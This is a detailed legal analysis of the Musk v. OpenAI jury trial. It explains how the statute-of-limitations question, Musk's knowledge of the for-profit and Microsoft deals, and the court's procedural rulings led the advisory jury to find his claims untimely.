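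Musk's difficulty was worse, because he was describing his own state of mind. He had to say that a for-profit launch and two Microsoft deals had not troubled him, but that a third deal revealed a theft. Much of his evidence of bad faith dated from the period when he said he was untroubled. Some of it did not weaken his argument on timing, since he could not have read Brockman's private notes or Microsoft's internal emails before he sued. But his lead lawyer also told the jury that OpenAI's leaders had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" from 2019 onwards. This was a strong argument on the merits, but it put the breach more than two years before the cut-off.

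## Weighing what Musk knew and when

Almost all the evidence about Musk's state of mind comes from well before or well after the three cut-off dates. The earlier documents and conversations date from the summer of 2017 to March 2021. The next significant evidence is a set of angry texts that Musk sent Altman in October 2022. The jurors therefore had to decide whether Musk had learned enough by early 2021 to suspect a breach, or whether he reasonably saw nothing wrong until late 2022.

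Musk said he held off suing because he came to distrust his co-founders "by degrees", according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. In his opening statement, which Courthouse News also covered, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, described "a tale of two Elons", in which Musk knew in the early years that OpenAI was heading for a for-profit arm but sued over it only once his own AI company had become a competitor.

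Gradual disillusionment is believable, and many people who fall out with a business partner would describe it that way. But it is a difficult account to rely on under inquiry notice, where reasonable suspicion is enough to start the limitations period, because someone who gradually loses trust becomes suspicious well before he is certain.

### The 2017 talks

For several weeks in August and September 2017, the founders discussed how to pay for the computing power that AGI would need. Much of what the jury learned about those talks came from Shivon Zilis, an unpaid adviser to OpenAI who carried messages between the founders. She met Musk there, later worked for him at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink, and had four children with him. She also joined OpenAI's board. The Verge (2026) rated her notes the most important evidence in the trial, ahead of Brockman's diary, because she seemed to be the only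 person writing down what the four men discussed.

Musk wanted control of any for-profit and thought his stake should reflect his position as the biggest backer. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he could hardly have been shocked by a for-profit OpenAI, since he had tried to own most of one. Musk also testified that he began losing confidence in Altman and Brockman during these negotiations, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

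Musk had gone further in his deposition, saying that in 2017 he felt he was being tricked and began to suspect that the others' "real goal was to create a closed-source maximum-profit entity", according to the January order published by FindLaw. That suspicion is close to a summary of the lawsuit he filed seven years later. OpenAI added in its October 2025 motion that he had stopped his large payments in August 2017, a month before he received the assurances he says he relied on.

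Musk answered that those assurances persuaded him. He agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he "understood what the forward structure was" and believed that it would stay a nonprofit and open source. In January 2018 Brockman was still telling him that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent for more than two and a half years after that, which is hard to explain if he was already sure that the others were swindling him.

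In 2017, OpenAI was still wholly a nonprofit and the earliest cut-off was four years away, so the evidence from that year is not very strong on its own. Musk's bid for control is more useful for judging whether he ever made his gifts conditional on OpenAI staying a nonprofit. The deposition testimony is stronger evidence on timing because it shows what he already suspected when the for-profit appeared.

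### The term sheet and the 2019 launch

On 31 August 2018, six months after Musk left the board, Altman sent him a draft term sheet (a short document setting out the main terms of an investment) for OpenAI LP. Musk did not reply. The January order gives the 2018 date, which fits better with OpenAI launching the company in March 2019 than the 2017 date in The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026).

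Musk told the jury that he "didn't read the fine print, just the headline" of the four-page document. Savitt then brought up Musk's deposition, in which he had said several times that he didn't think he had read the document or looked at it closely, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The headline Musk remembered at trial was that investors should view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

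Musk's testimony changed only slightly between deposition and trial, and he may simply have remembered more after seeing the document again. But a sceptical juror would have noticed that the one part he now recalled reading was also the part that best supported his case.

Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, also looked at the term sheet and wrote to Zilis that it was a "Pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure", as Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. He testified that he had thought a for-profit asking for donations "wasn't realistic" and that he never discussed the document with Musk.

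This helps Musk on what he actually knew, because if Birchall kept his opinion to himself, Musk did not learn from him that the donation language was window dressing. It also hurts Musk on what he should have known, because Birchall reached that opinion without any investigation, by reading four pages that Altman had also sent to Musk.

On March 6, 2019, Altman wrote to Musk again with a draft of the public announcement and explained that OpenAI had set up the capped-profit company so that "all investors are clear that they should never expect a profit". Musk's response to that line was "I assumed he meant what he said", according to Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

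This email is Musk's best evidence of reassurance from the period, but it is ambiguous. A charity might tell its backers never to expect a profit because their money is a gift, but a start-up might say the same because most start-ups fail. In the same email, Altman wrote that the company had "raised the first round", which is how founders talk about selling shares. Musk again did not reply.

Musk wrote to Altman on 11 March, the day OpenAI announced its for-profit company. Press coverage had linked Musk to it, and he asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". OpenAI's lawyers also showed the jury that Musk had considered investing but declined, saying he was "supportive in spirit", according to Local News Matters (2026).

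These messages showed that Musk knew about the for-profit more than two years before the first cut-off, and he didn't deny it. He answered that a for-profit arm was acceptable as long as it capped investors' returns. Savitt asked him to identify any message from 2018 or 2019 in which he had objected. Musk raised his voice and repeated that he was fine with a capped for-profit, and Savitt replied that this wasn't his question.

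Savitt's question was effective in the courtroom, but it is less useful than it looks for establishing when Musk knew. One explanation for Musk's silence in 2019 is that he saw nothing to object to, which is what he says happened. His silence is better evidence that he never attached the conditions.

The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's first investment, which the two companies announced in July 2019. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk testified that the investment did not trouble him because Microsoft's return was capped, though he acknowledged that a cap could be so high that it was no limit. When Savitt pressed him on whether OpenAI had kept its promises as long as it capped profits, Musk answered, "It depends on how high the cap is," as quoted in Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

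That answer is sensible, and it may have hurt Musk more than the argument about fine print. If the height of the cap determines whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, a donor who cares about the promise needs to know the figure. Altman seems never to have given it to Musk, but the court record contains no sign that Musk asked for it. When Musk wrote to Altman about the for-profit on the day it launched, he asked only that people not think he owned any of it.

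### What Musk could learn from Zilis

Musk also had a source inside OpenAI. After he left the board in February 2018, Zilis asked him whether he would prefer that she "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or begin to distance herself from the other founders. He chose the first. She then told him and another of his employees some of what was happening there.

Altman invited Zilis onto the board in 2020, and she stayed until 2023. She and Musk had twins in 2021 but kept his paternity confidential. She told Altman and Brockman only in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. OpenAI's lawyers used messages from these years to argue that she had kept Musk informed of the company's decisions after he left, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Zilis testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with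 him once she was on the board.

The evidence of what Musk knew is much better for 2018 and 2019 than for later years. In those two years there was an agreed channel of communication, and documents show that news of the for-profit reached him, some of it through Zilis. Robertson reports that she forwarded him Altman's email about investors never expecting a profit. From 2020, the argument that he knew depends more on Zilis's opportunities to tell him. Jurors may have found it hard to believe that she and Musk never talked about OpenAI while working together and raising children together, but even if they disbelieved her denial, they could not have known from that alone what she told him or when.

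She was on the board when Microsoft made its second investment in March 2021, so if Musk learned its terms before the cut-offs, he most likely learned them from her. But it would be odd to hold her access against him. Directors normally have to keep board business confidential, and "reasonable diligence" can hardly require a donor to get a director to break that duty.

### September 2020

Musk made his last rent payment on 14 September 2020. News broke on 22 September that OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the predecessor of the language model behind ChatGPT. Two days later, Musk joined a Twitter conversation about the licence. One user had written that OpenAI was supposed to "democratize" the technology, and another had suggested renaming it "ClosedAI". Musk replied, "This does seem like the opposite of open." He added that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

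Russell Cohen, Microsoft's lead lawyer, built his short cross-examination around that post. He got Musk to confirm earlier testimony that he was "literal" and "said what he meant", then showed him the post and asked whether he had fully understood in September 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Musk said that he had meant it at the time, but that Altman had since reassured him that OpenAI was still on mission and free to release its technology to the public. Cohen had Musk confirm the date of the post, then ended his questioning.

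The post's date mattered most for the claim against Microsoft, because Musk wrote the post almost fourteen months before that claim's cut-off of 14 November 2021. It also came ten months before the cut-off for the charitable trust claim and nearly two years before the one for unjust enrichment, so it helped OpenAI as much as it helped Microsoft.

If Musk's Twitter post stood alone, it would be fair to call it ambiguous. It was a two-sentence reply to strangers, not a legal opinion, and Musk, like many people, exaggerates online. The word "captured" could mean anything from owning a company to having too much influence over it.

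Musk also complained to Altman directly in 2020 that OpenAI looked "hypocritical" and should "at least change the name", according to Robertson. He testified that he stopped paying the rent that year because he no longer trusted Altman after the GPT-3 licence, and that he then believed OpenAI was no longer an "open-sourced" charity, as Courthouse News paraphrased it. But his last payment came eight days before the news of the licence, so he may have meant that the licence was why he never made another one.

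That testimony was probably more damaging than the post. If Musk believed in 2020 that OpenAI had stopped being open source, he believed it had broken one of the two conditions he says he put on his gifts, and he acted on that belief by withholding money. The paraphrase leaves some doubt, because he may have been describing a view he became sure of later. Elsewhere in his testimony, he told the jury that he concluded only around late 2022 that OpenAI was breaking the deal.

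The testimony also weakens his answer about the post. Musk asked the jury to accept that Altman's assurances had settled his worries after September 2020, but he had also told them that by then he no longer trusted Altman. Altman could have regained his trust, but one might then expect Musk to have resumed his payments, and he never did.

Microsoft executives seem to have thought Musk had a grievance. In notes of an October 2020 meeting, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, talked about needing to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Musk's lawyers used the notes to show that Microsoft knew it might be helping with a breach. The notes can also be used against Musk, because if Nadella could see within weeks that Musk objected to a closed OpenAI, it's harder for Musk to say that he had not yet noticed anything worth investigating.

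On 11 May 2026 Nadella testified that Musk never contacted him to say that Microsoft's investments violated any special terms or commitments, according to Quartz (2026). This helped Microsoft argue that it knew of no conditions on Musk's gifts, but it proves very little about when Musk learned of any violation. Musk might have stayed silent because he saw no violation, because he thought the matter was between him and Altman, or because there were no special terms. Only the first explanation bears on the deadline, and it favours Musk, if anything.

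### The 2021 deal

In March 2021, five months before the earliest cut-off, Microsoft invested another $2 billion and gained wider rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology. Savitt treated Musk's failure to object as acceptance. Musk gave the same reason for not objecting as he had for the 2019 deal, that a capped investment in a nonprofit's subsidiary was consistent with the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

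It is unclear when Musk learned the terms of the deal, or even that it had happened, and he could not have treated an investment he hadn't heard of as a warning. His lawyers might have emphasized that more. Instead, they presented him as having looked at the first two deals and found them acceptable.

More seriously, his answer about caps addresses only one of his two conditions. Caps may explain why an investment did not turn the charity into a business, but not why he was content with a deal that expanded Microsoft's rights to the technology, six months after he had publicly complained that one exclusive licence was the opposite of open. On the technology rights, he had only Altman's reassurance.

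### The "bait and switch" texts and the 2023 deal

In January, Musk's lawyers said he discovered the wrong in 2023, when the $10 billion Microsoft deal became public. At trial they put the discovery slightly earlier. Molo told jurors in his opening that news of the deal had spread in 2022 and that it was "a horse of a completely different color", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The evidence for the earlier date is a text exchange between Musk and Altman, which *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto, 2026) dates to October 2022. Musk wrote that he was "disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation", that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and B round funding", and, "What's going on here this is a bait and switch." Altman agreed that it "feels bad" and replied that "we offered you equity when we established the cap profit", an offer he said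 was still open. Musk told the jury that he then asked for a legal investigation and had lost faith in OpenAI. *What's going on here this is a bait and switch* (The Verge, 2026) reports both the messages and this testimony.

The October 2022 texts came after all three cut-offs, so they could not make Musk's claims late. If they mark when he first had reason to suspect a breach, he sued in time on every claim, though with only about two months to spare on unjust enrichment. They also show him starting to ask questions, as the law expects of someone who is suspicious. No other document supports his account of the timing as strongly.

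The wording is less helpful to him. Seed, A and B rounds are the successive stages at which investors buy into a start-up, so Musk was writing like an early backer who had ended up without shares. When Molo asked Altman whether Musk wasn't really accusing him of stealing a charity, Altman looked confused and answered, "No?" Altman's reminder that Musk had turned down equity also put on record that the two had discussed ownership of the for-profit around the time OpenAI created it. But with "bait and switch," Musk was still accusing somebody of promising one thing and delivering another, so both grievances may have been real.

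Musk said he changed his mind because of the size of the deal. At $10 billion, he said, "there's no way Microsoft is just giving that as a donation". This explanation is at least coherent. If he took the term sheet's headline literally, he may have thought of the earlier investors as donors who might get something back, and $10 billion was too much for anyone to think of that way. However, Nadella testified that Microsoft's funding had been commercial from the beginning. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 12* also describes Eddy showing the jury exhibits to argue that Musk had never objected to raising as much as $10 billion.

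Musk said that everything depended on the height of the cap. The January order gives both the caps and the sums invested, so each cap can be expressed as a multiple of the investment.

| Deal | Invested | Most Microsoft could take out | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

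Measured as a multiple of the money invested, the 2019 deal was the most generous of the three. If the annual increases compound, the cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment would not have reached 20 times the amount invested until about 2031. That weakens the idea that only the first two deals had reasonable caps. Musk could fairly reply that $60 billion is far more than $20 billion whatever the multiple, that a cap with no final ceiling is different in kind, and that nobody had given him the 2019 figure. But the last reply would change his account from having approved the 2019 cap because it was modest to having approved it without knowing what it was.

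Musk has a better argument about the rights to the technology. While questioning Altman, Molo listed terms that OpenAI and Microsoft had worked out after 2020 and pointed out that none of them were in the 2018 term sheet. This was a reasonable point, though Lopatto (2026) mocked it as an inquiry into "the linear nature of time". Savitt had spent much effort on whether Musk read the term sheet, but Musk could have read every word of it without learning what Microsoft would receive in 2023.

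Eddy replied effectively by pointing to Zilis, the director closest to Musk, who voted to approve the 2023 deal that Musk called a theft. Zilis may have been mistaken, or Musk may have had higher standards, but her vote makes the change look less obvious than he said it was.

### How the closing arguments treated timing

The lawyers summed up on 14 May. Timing was a delicate subject for Molo, who addressed it by explaining why Musk accepted the first two Microsoft deals and rejected the third. He said that the returns on the first two were capped at amounts Musk considered appropriate, but that in late 2022 Musk learned the terms of a deal that was far larger and gave away far more of OpenAI's technology.

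OpenAI argued that Musk had waited too long and could not claim for harms before August 2021, according to CP24's *Musk, OpenAI lawyers begin closing arguments in landmark trial* (2026). The judge's instruction went further and excluded late claims entirely. Eddy took the jurors through the company's exhibits in chronological order. The Verge's *Closing time* (2026) described this as devastating and was scathing about Molo, who stumbled over his words and once called Brockman "Greg Altman".

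A simple chronology helps a defendant a lot when arguing that a suit was filed too late. The jurors had heard three weeks of testimony out of order. Once they saw the term sheet, the launch, the first Microsoft deal and the Twitter post lined up by date, they could see how much had happened before August 2021 with little explanation from Eddy.

She also reminded the jurors that Musk had taken part in many of the discussions about a for-profit before he left the board. She called him "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). That description was too strong if she meant it to cover timing, since the October 2022 texts corroborate his account of when he became angry. It was fairer about the reassurance he said he received after his 2020 post, because his evidence for that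 seems to have been mainly his own word.

Cohen ended on the deadline and the Twitter post. When they deliberated, he told the jurors, they should "Just remember the tweet."

Molo put most of his effort into attacking Altman's honesty. Bloomberg reported that he argued the defendants could not win unless the jurors trusted and believed Altman. That may have been a good strategy on the merits, where much depended on what Altman had promised, but the argument was wrong on timing. A juror could have thought Altman a habitual liar and still found that Musk sued too late, because the evidence for lateness was mostly what Musk had received, written and said under oath. Attacking Altman helped explain how Musk might have been fooled, but it gave the jurors no reason to think he was still being fooled in 2021, after he had stopped paying because he didn't trust Altman.

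### What can be inferred from the verdict

The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can say which piece of evidence decided the case. They answered yes-or-no questions after less than two hours of deliberation, according to Michigan Public. They did not have to pick a date or say whether Musk actually knew of his claims or only should have known. They had to agree on the answer, but different jurors may have relied on different evidence, such as the term sheet or the rent.

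Some coverage implies more than that. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that the jury found Musk aware of the restructuring plans "as early as 2021". But 2021 is only the cut-off year for the trust claim. The jurors would have given the same answer if they thought he should have known in 2019 or 2020.

The evidence from 2020 was probably the defendants' strongest. The 2019 messages prove that Musk knew about the for-profit, but he answered that he thought a capped for-profit was allowed. A juror also had to decide that he should have asked about the cap and about what the new company owned. That is not a hard conclusion to reach about a donor of $38 million, especially one who had suspected his co-founders of this very plan in 2017. In 2020, by his own testimony, he thought that OpenAI was no longer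 open and stopped funding it. For that evidence, a juror only had to disbelieve that Altman had talked him out of that view.

The influence of the Twitter post is even harder to judge. Cohen had offered it as the reason to find the claim against Microsoft too late, but the jurors never had to decide that, because the claim failed along with the one it depended on (Field, 2026). The post may have persuaded them that Musk sued OpenAI too late, or they may have concluded that from the 2019 documents without giving the post much thought.

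## Why the jury's answer on timing ended the case

Musk's federal suit had been going for 21 months before anyone decided whether he had filed it too late. That question came first on the jury's verdict form, and because the jurors found that he had, they never reached the merits.

### The rulings before trial

The first major pretrial ruling was on Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion until the trial. To get one, a plaintiff generally has to show that he is likely to win and that he will otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 4 March 2025 for reasons unrelated to timing. She wrote that the existence of a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, so Musk had not shown that he was likely to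 win.

The judge was also sceptical that Musk would suffer irreparable harm. At a hearing the month before, she had called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires" and asked why Musk gave so much without a written contract. When his lawyer said that Musk and Altman had been very close, she replied that it was "just a lot of money" to give "on a handshake" (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*). After the hearing, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and she wrote that the bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

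The judge took the possible harm to the public seriously enough to offer an early trial on the core claims, as soon as autumn 2025. She thought the whole case would not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. In April 2025 she divided the claims into two phases and put the claims about Musk's donations first.

The judge used the word "toss-up" a second time when OpenAI asked her to dismiss the fraud claim. The question was whether Altman and Brockman had made "legally binding promises" in 2017, as OpenAI recalled in its October 2025 motion. This time the uncertainty helped Musk, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a close question is enough to let the claim proceed. She also declined to dismiss the fraud claims as filed too late, partly because she could not settle the dates that early in the case.

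The October motion was for summary judgment, which is judgment without a trial. In deciding such a motion, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing it. OpenAI proposed 2017 and 2019 as dates by which Musk had discovered the alleged fraud.

In her order of 15 January 2026, which FindLaw published, Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's suspicion of a swindle in 2017 a "hunch". She thought it did not conclusively show that Musk knew he couldn't rely on his co-founders, because they later reassured him and he kept donating. For 2019, OpenAI relied on events including Musk's own proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, the term sheet, the draft announcement and Microsoft's first investment. Musk replied that the change had been gradual and the disclosures incomplete. The judge concluded that these "competing narratives" left a genuine dispute about when he discovered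 the fraud or should have discovered it.

Her reasoning is more persuasive for 2017 than for 2019. She explained why an early suspicion might have faded, but not why a donor who received the 2019 emails would have had no reason to ask questions. Inquiry notice requires only such a reason. Still, the parties disagreed about what a reasonable donor would have made of those emails, and courts usually leave such questions for trial unless only one answer is possible.

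OpenAI's motion to end the case early did not argue that Musk's claim for breach of charitable trust was late, so the jurors were the first to decide that point. The January ruling on the motion was therefore narrower than the Daily Journal suggested when it reported that Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case because Musk's version of events put his claims within the three-year window for breach of charitable trust.

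Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the January ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given false assurances, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). He slightly overstated the ruling, since the judge had found only enough evidence to require a trial.

### One trial or several

At the January hearing, Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would probably have a jury first decide when the alleged fraud took place. According to The Republic (2026), the trial would move on to the fraud itself only if that date fell within three years of the suit. By 16 March she had dropped this plan, writing in an order published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that she "will not bifurcate the trial".

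A short trial on timing alone might have ended the case in days, and the public would have learned much less about Brockman's diary. With hindsight, that looks like the better choice, but it would have saved less than it seems because much of the same evidence bore on both timing and the merits. Eddy said in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that OpenAI's timing defence "largely overlapped" with its defence on the merits. In both, OpenAI argued that Musk had known for years that the mission would take billions of dollars, and that he had pushed for a for-profit he would control. The founders would probably have had to testify about 2017 and 2019 at either kind of trial, and if Musk had won on timing, they would have had to testify twice.

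*Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains two March rulings on evidence that affected the argument about timing. One concerned Musk's relationship with Zilis, which he wanted to keep out of the trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let it in, partly because it was relevant to Zilis's role as a "conduit" between him and OpenAI.

Musk also wanted to use social media posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. His lawyers said the posts tended to show that Musk had no reason to discover OpenAI's transformation sooner. The judge excluded them, pointing out that Musk had already said that in 2023 he reached his conclusion about OpenAI and hired lawyers to investigate. By May 2024, he had also been suing OpenAI in state court for more than two months.

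### Why the jury was only advisory

Until April, the parties were preparing for an ordinary jury trial. Gonzalez Rogers then proposed using an advisory jury and splitting the trial into separate phases for liability and remedies. Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on 16 April, according to Berg (2026), in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*.

A judge can do this because of a division in the old English courts. The common-law courts, which mostly awarded damages, used juries. The courts of equity, which handled trusts and could order people to act as well as to pay, sat without them. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in federal court only for the kind of claims the common-law courts heard. A judge decides equitable claims herself, though the federal rules allow her to seat an advisory jury.

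Breach of charitable trust is plainly an equitable claim. Unjust enrichment is harder to classify, because Musk's theory, quasi-contract, developed in the common-law courts. But in *Teamsters v. Terry* (1990), the US Supreme Court gave more weight to the remedy a plaintiff wants than to the history of the claim. Musk wanted the court to remove two executives, dismantle a company and transfer the defendants' gains to a charity. These remedies look much more like equitable relief than ordinary damages. In any case, nobody insisted on a binding jury verdict.

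Fraud was the exception, because a claim for damages for fraud is a common-law claim, and Musk could have demanded a binding jury verdict on it. Under *Beacon Theatres v. Westover* (1959), when a claim that carries a jury right shares facts with an equitable one, the jury normally has to decide the shared facts first, and the judge must then follow its findings. A jury finding about when Musk learned that his co-founders had misled him could therefore have largely settled whether his other claims were filed on time.

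Musk dropped his two fraud claims days before the trial. In one, he alleged that Altman and Brockman had made promises they did not intend to keep. In the other, for constructive fraud, he alleged that they had misled him in breach of a duty they owed him as a donor. Both claims had survived the January ruling. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) report in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* that Musk told the judge he wanted to "streamline" the case, and that she agreed on 24 April, the Friday before jury selection. They count two remaining claims, leaving out the one against Microsoft.

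Musk had accepted an advisory jury eight days earlier, when the fraud claims were still formally in the case, so he may already have planned to drop them.

Simplicity was a good enough reason to favor the charitable trust claim over the fraud claims, but it probably wasn't the only one. The fraud claims rested on assurances from September 2017, and Musk had testified that he grew suspicious that same year. He would have had to prove that he relied on those assurances while OpenAI quoted that testimony against him. The charitable trust claim did not require him to prove that anyone had lied. It also let him argue that the wrong happened in 2023, which he could not do with a fraud claim based on statements from 2017.

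The jurors were another source of uncertainty. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors 'Rose Up to the Plate,' Judge Seats Nine* (2026) reports that the judge and lawyers chose nine people from a pool of 40 in about five hours. Several in the pool disliked Musk, mainly because of his work for the Trump administration. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed one who said he couldn't put his feelings aside, but refused other requests to remove people for bias. "The reality is that people don't like him," she said of Musk, adding that many people didn't like Altman either. An advisory jury somewhat reduces the risk from juror bias, because the judge remains responsible for the result.

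### Why remedies came separately

Gonzalez Rogers ordered the trial split into liability and remedies phases on 17 April, reversing her position of a month earlier, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). The jury would hear only the liability phase. She would hear the remedies phase without the jury and decide what, if anything, OpenAI and Microsoft should give up.

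The split followed from Musk's request for equitable remedies, which were for the judge to decide, so jurors had no need to sit through days of testimony about valuations. It also kept them from hearing that Musk was seeking as much as $134 billion, which might have made it hard to consider liability on its own. Some jurors might have been impressed by the figure, and others might have thought it absurd for someone who had donated $38 million.

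The judge may also have postponed the subject of remedies until after closing arguments to give OpenAI more time to prepare. In the second week of April, OpenAI had complained that Musk's proposed remedies were a last-minute surprise and accused him of a "legal ambush". The postponement gave OpenAI several more weeks.

### The verdict form

The verdict form had eight questions. Musk was suing about twenty OpenAI companies, but only two, the nonprofit and the for-profit, appeared on the form. In March the judge had ordered the parties to agree on how a verdict would affect the rest.

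Chakraborty gives the fullest account of the completed form. Question 1 was whether the statute of limitations barred the claim for breach of charitable trust. The jurors ticked "YES", so they skipped the questions about who was at fault and went to Question 3, which was whether the statute also barred the claim for unjust enrichment. They ticked "YES" again, which under the form's instructions meant skipping all the remaining questions. The presiding juror signed and dated the form.

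Chakraborty gives numbers for only those two questions. Three questions on timing, three on liability, one on laches and one on unclean hands would make eight, which fits every account of the form.

| Claim or defence | Was it too late? | Was the defendant liable, or did the defence succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Yes (Question 1) | Skipped |
| Unjust enrichment | Yes (Question 3) | Skipped |
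| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | Skipped | Skipped |
| Laches | Does not apply | Skipped |
| Unclean hands | Does not apply | Skipped |

The jury's second yes followed almost automatically from its first, because Musk relied on the same events for both claims and the cut-off for unjust enrichment was a year later. The jurors had little left to decide after the first question, but they did answer the second, so the Daily Journal was wrong to write that the panel "didn't make it past the first question".

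Some reports treated the answers as a verdict on the merits. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) correctly notes that the jurors answered only two of the eight questions, but it wrongly describes their verdict as a finding that the defendants "did not breach" the trust.

Putting the timing question first on the verdict form is sensible because it can save jurors from difficult questions that won't affect the outcome. But if the jury finds the claims late, nobody learns what it thought about the other questions. Gonzalez Rogers could have asked the jury to answer every question regardless. Deliberations would have taken longer, but if a higher court ever disagreed about the deadline, it would have had a jury's view of the merits.

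### What happened to the claim against Microsoft

Reports conflict about why Microsoft won. The Daily Journal reports that the jury found in Microsoft's favour "on statute of limitations grounds", and MLex gives the same reason for every defendant's win. Chakraborty and Law360 report that the jurors never reached the questions about Microsoft.

Chakraborty and Law360 are almost certainly right. Microsoft had a separate timing question, with a cut-off date of November 2021, and the instruction to skip ahead covered that question. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the claims the court dismissed "as untimely" were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which also fits their account. The judge dismissed the Microsoft claim aloud in the same session, but no juror had found it untimely.

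The aiding and abetting claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim. In her second pretrial order, Gonzalez Rogers had described aiding and abetting as "secondary" liability, meaning that a defendant is liable for someone else's wrong. That description helped Musk in March, when Microsoft tried to exclude his damages expert for not separating the gains from Microsoft's conduct from the gains from OpenAI's. The judge ruled that the expert didn't have to separate them, because Microsoft would be liable for OpenAI's wrong. When the charitable trust claim failed in May, Microsoft could no longer be liable for aiding and abetting.

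The shortcut does not work in every case, though. A plaintiff suing someone for helping with a wrong has to show that the wrong happened, but does not have to win a case against the main wrongdoer. In principle, a plaintiff could miss the deadline for suing a dishonest trustee and still be in time to sue the bank that helped the trustee, if the plaintiff reasonably discovered the bank's role only later.

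This probably could not have saved Musk's claim. If he should have known of the breach before August 2021, he should also have known of it before November 2021. He would have had to argue that he had no reason to suspect Microsoft's role until after that date. But Microsoft had announced its first investment in 2019, and Musk had posted in 2020 that it had "captured" OpenAI. If the jurors had reached the Microsoft question, they would very probably have answered "YES" a third time.

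### What the jurors did not decide

Gonzalez Rogers had called it a toss-up whether Musk had given his money for a specific purpose. Musk's lawyers relied on messages from 2015 in which Altman asked for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they needed to discuss governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman wrote that he was planning a "pure play" nonprofit. OpenAI argued that Musk had supported only its general purposes. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, and it said that Musk had access to them and never objected.

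In January the judge had made this question somewhat easier for Musk by ruling that a gift can have a specific purpose even if the purpose matches the charity's own mission. Musk still had to prove that he attached terms. The 2015 messages suggest that he did, but in them he asked to discuss conditions without saying what they were.

If there was a trust, the next question was whether OpenAI had breached it. Musk's side argued that OpenAI had moved its technology and staff into a for-profit in exchange for a stake in it, and then made deals with Microsoft that left the nonprofit without meaningful resources. OpenAI answered that donations could never have paid for the mission. It called experts to show that many other nonprofits depend on commercial income, and pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth roughly $200 billion.

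The jurors would have had to judge the 2025 restructuring without knowing that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are responsible for supervising charities, had both looked into it and not objected. OpenAI wanted the jurors to know this, but Gonzalez Rogers let its witnesses say only that there had been negotiations, not how they ended. The limit was fair to Musk, because nobody from either office was going to testify and his lawyers would have had no one to cross-examine.

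The unjust enrichment claim raised the question of who had gained at Musk's expense. His lawyers pointed to Brockman's $30 billion stake. They also said that Altman owned more than $1.65 billion of shares in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which later made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. The defendants replied that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years ago, and that its nonprofit was now among the best funded in the world. Brockman's stake was a much better example for Musk. Altman's outside investments may show a conflict of interest, but it's less clear that he made that money from Musk's donations.

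The jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had knowingly helped. Microsoft could counter its executives' emails and notes about Musk and other donors with its investment agreements. In each agreement, OpenAI confirmed that the deal would not breach an obligation to anyone else. Such promises are standard in large deals, so they show that Microsoft sought the usual assurance, but not necessarily that its executives believed it.

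Two defences would have remained even if Musk had won on timing and on the merits. The first was laches, the defence that Musk had delayed unreasonably and caused harm by doing so. Musk answered it with essentially the same argument he had made about the deadline. Jurors who accepted that argument on the deadline would probably have rejected laches too, although the billions that others had invested in the meantime gave OpenAI good evidence of harm.

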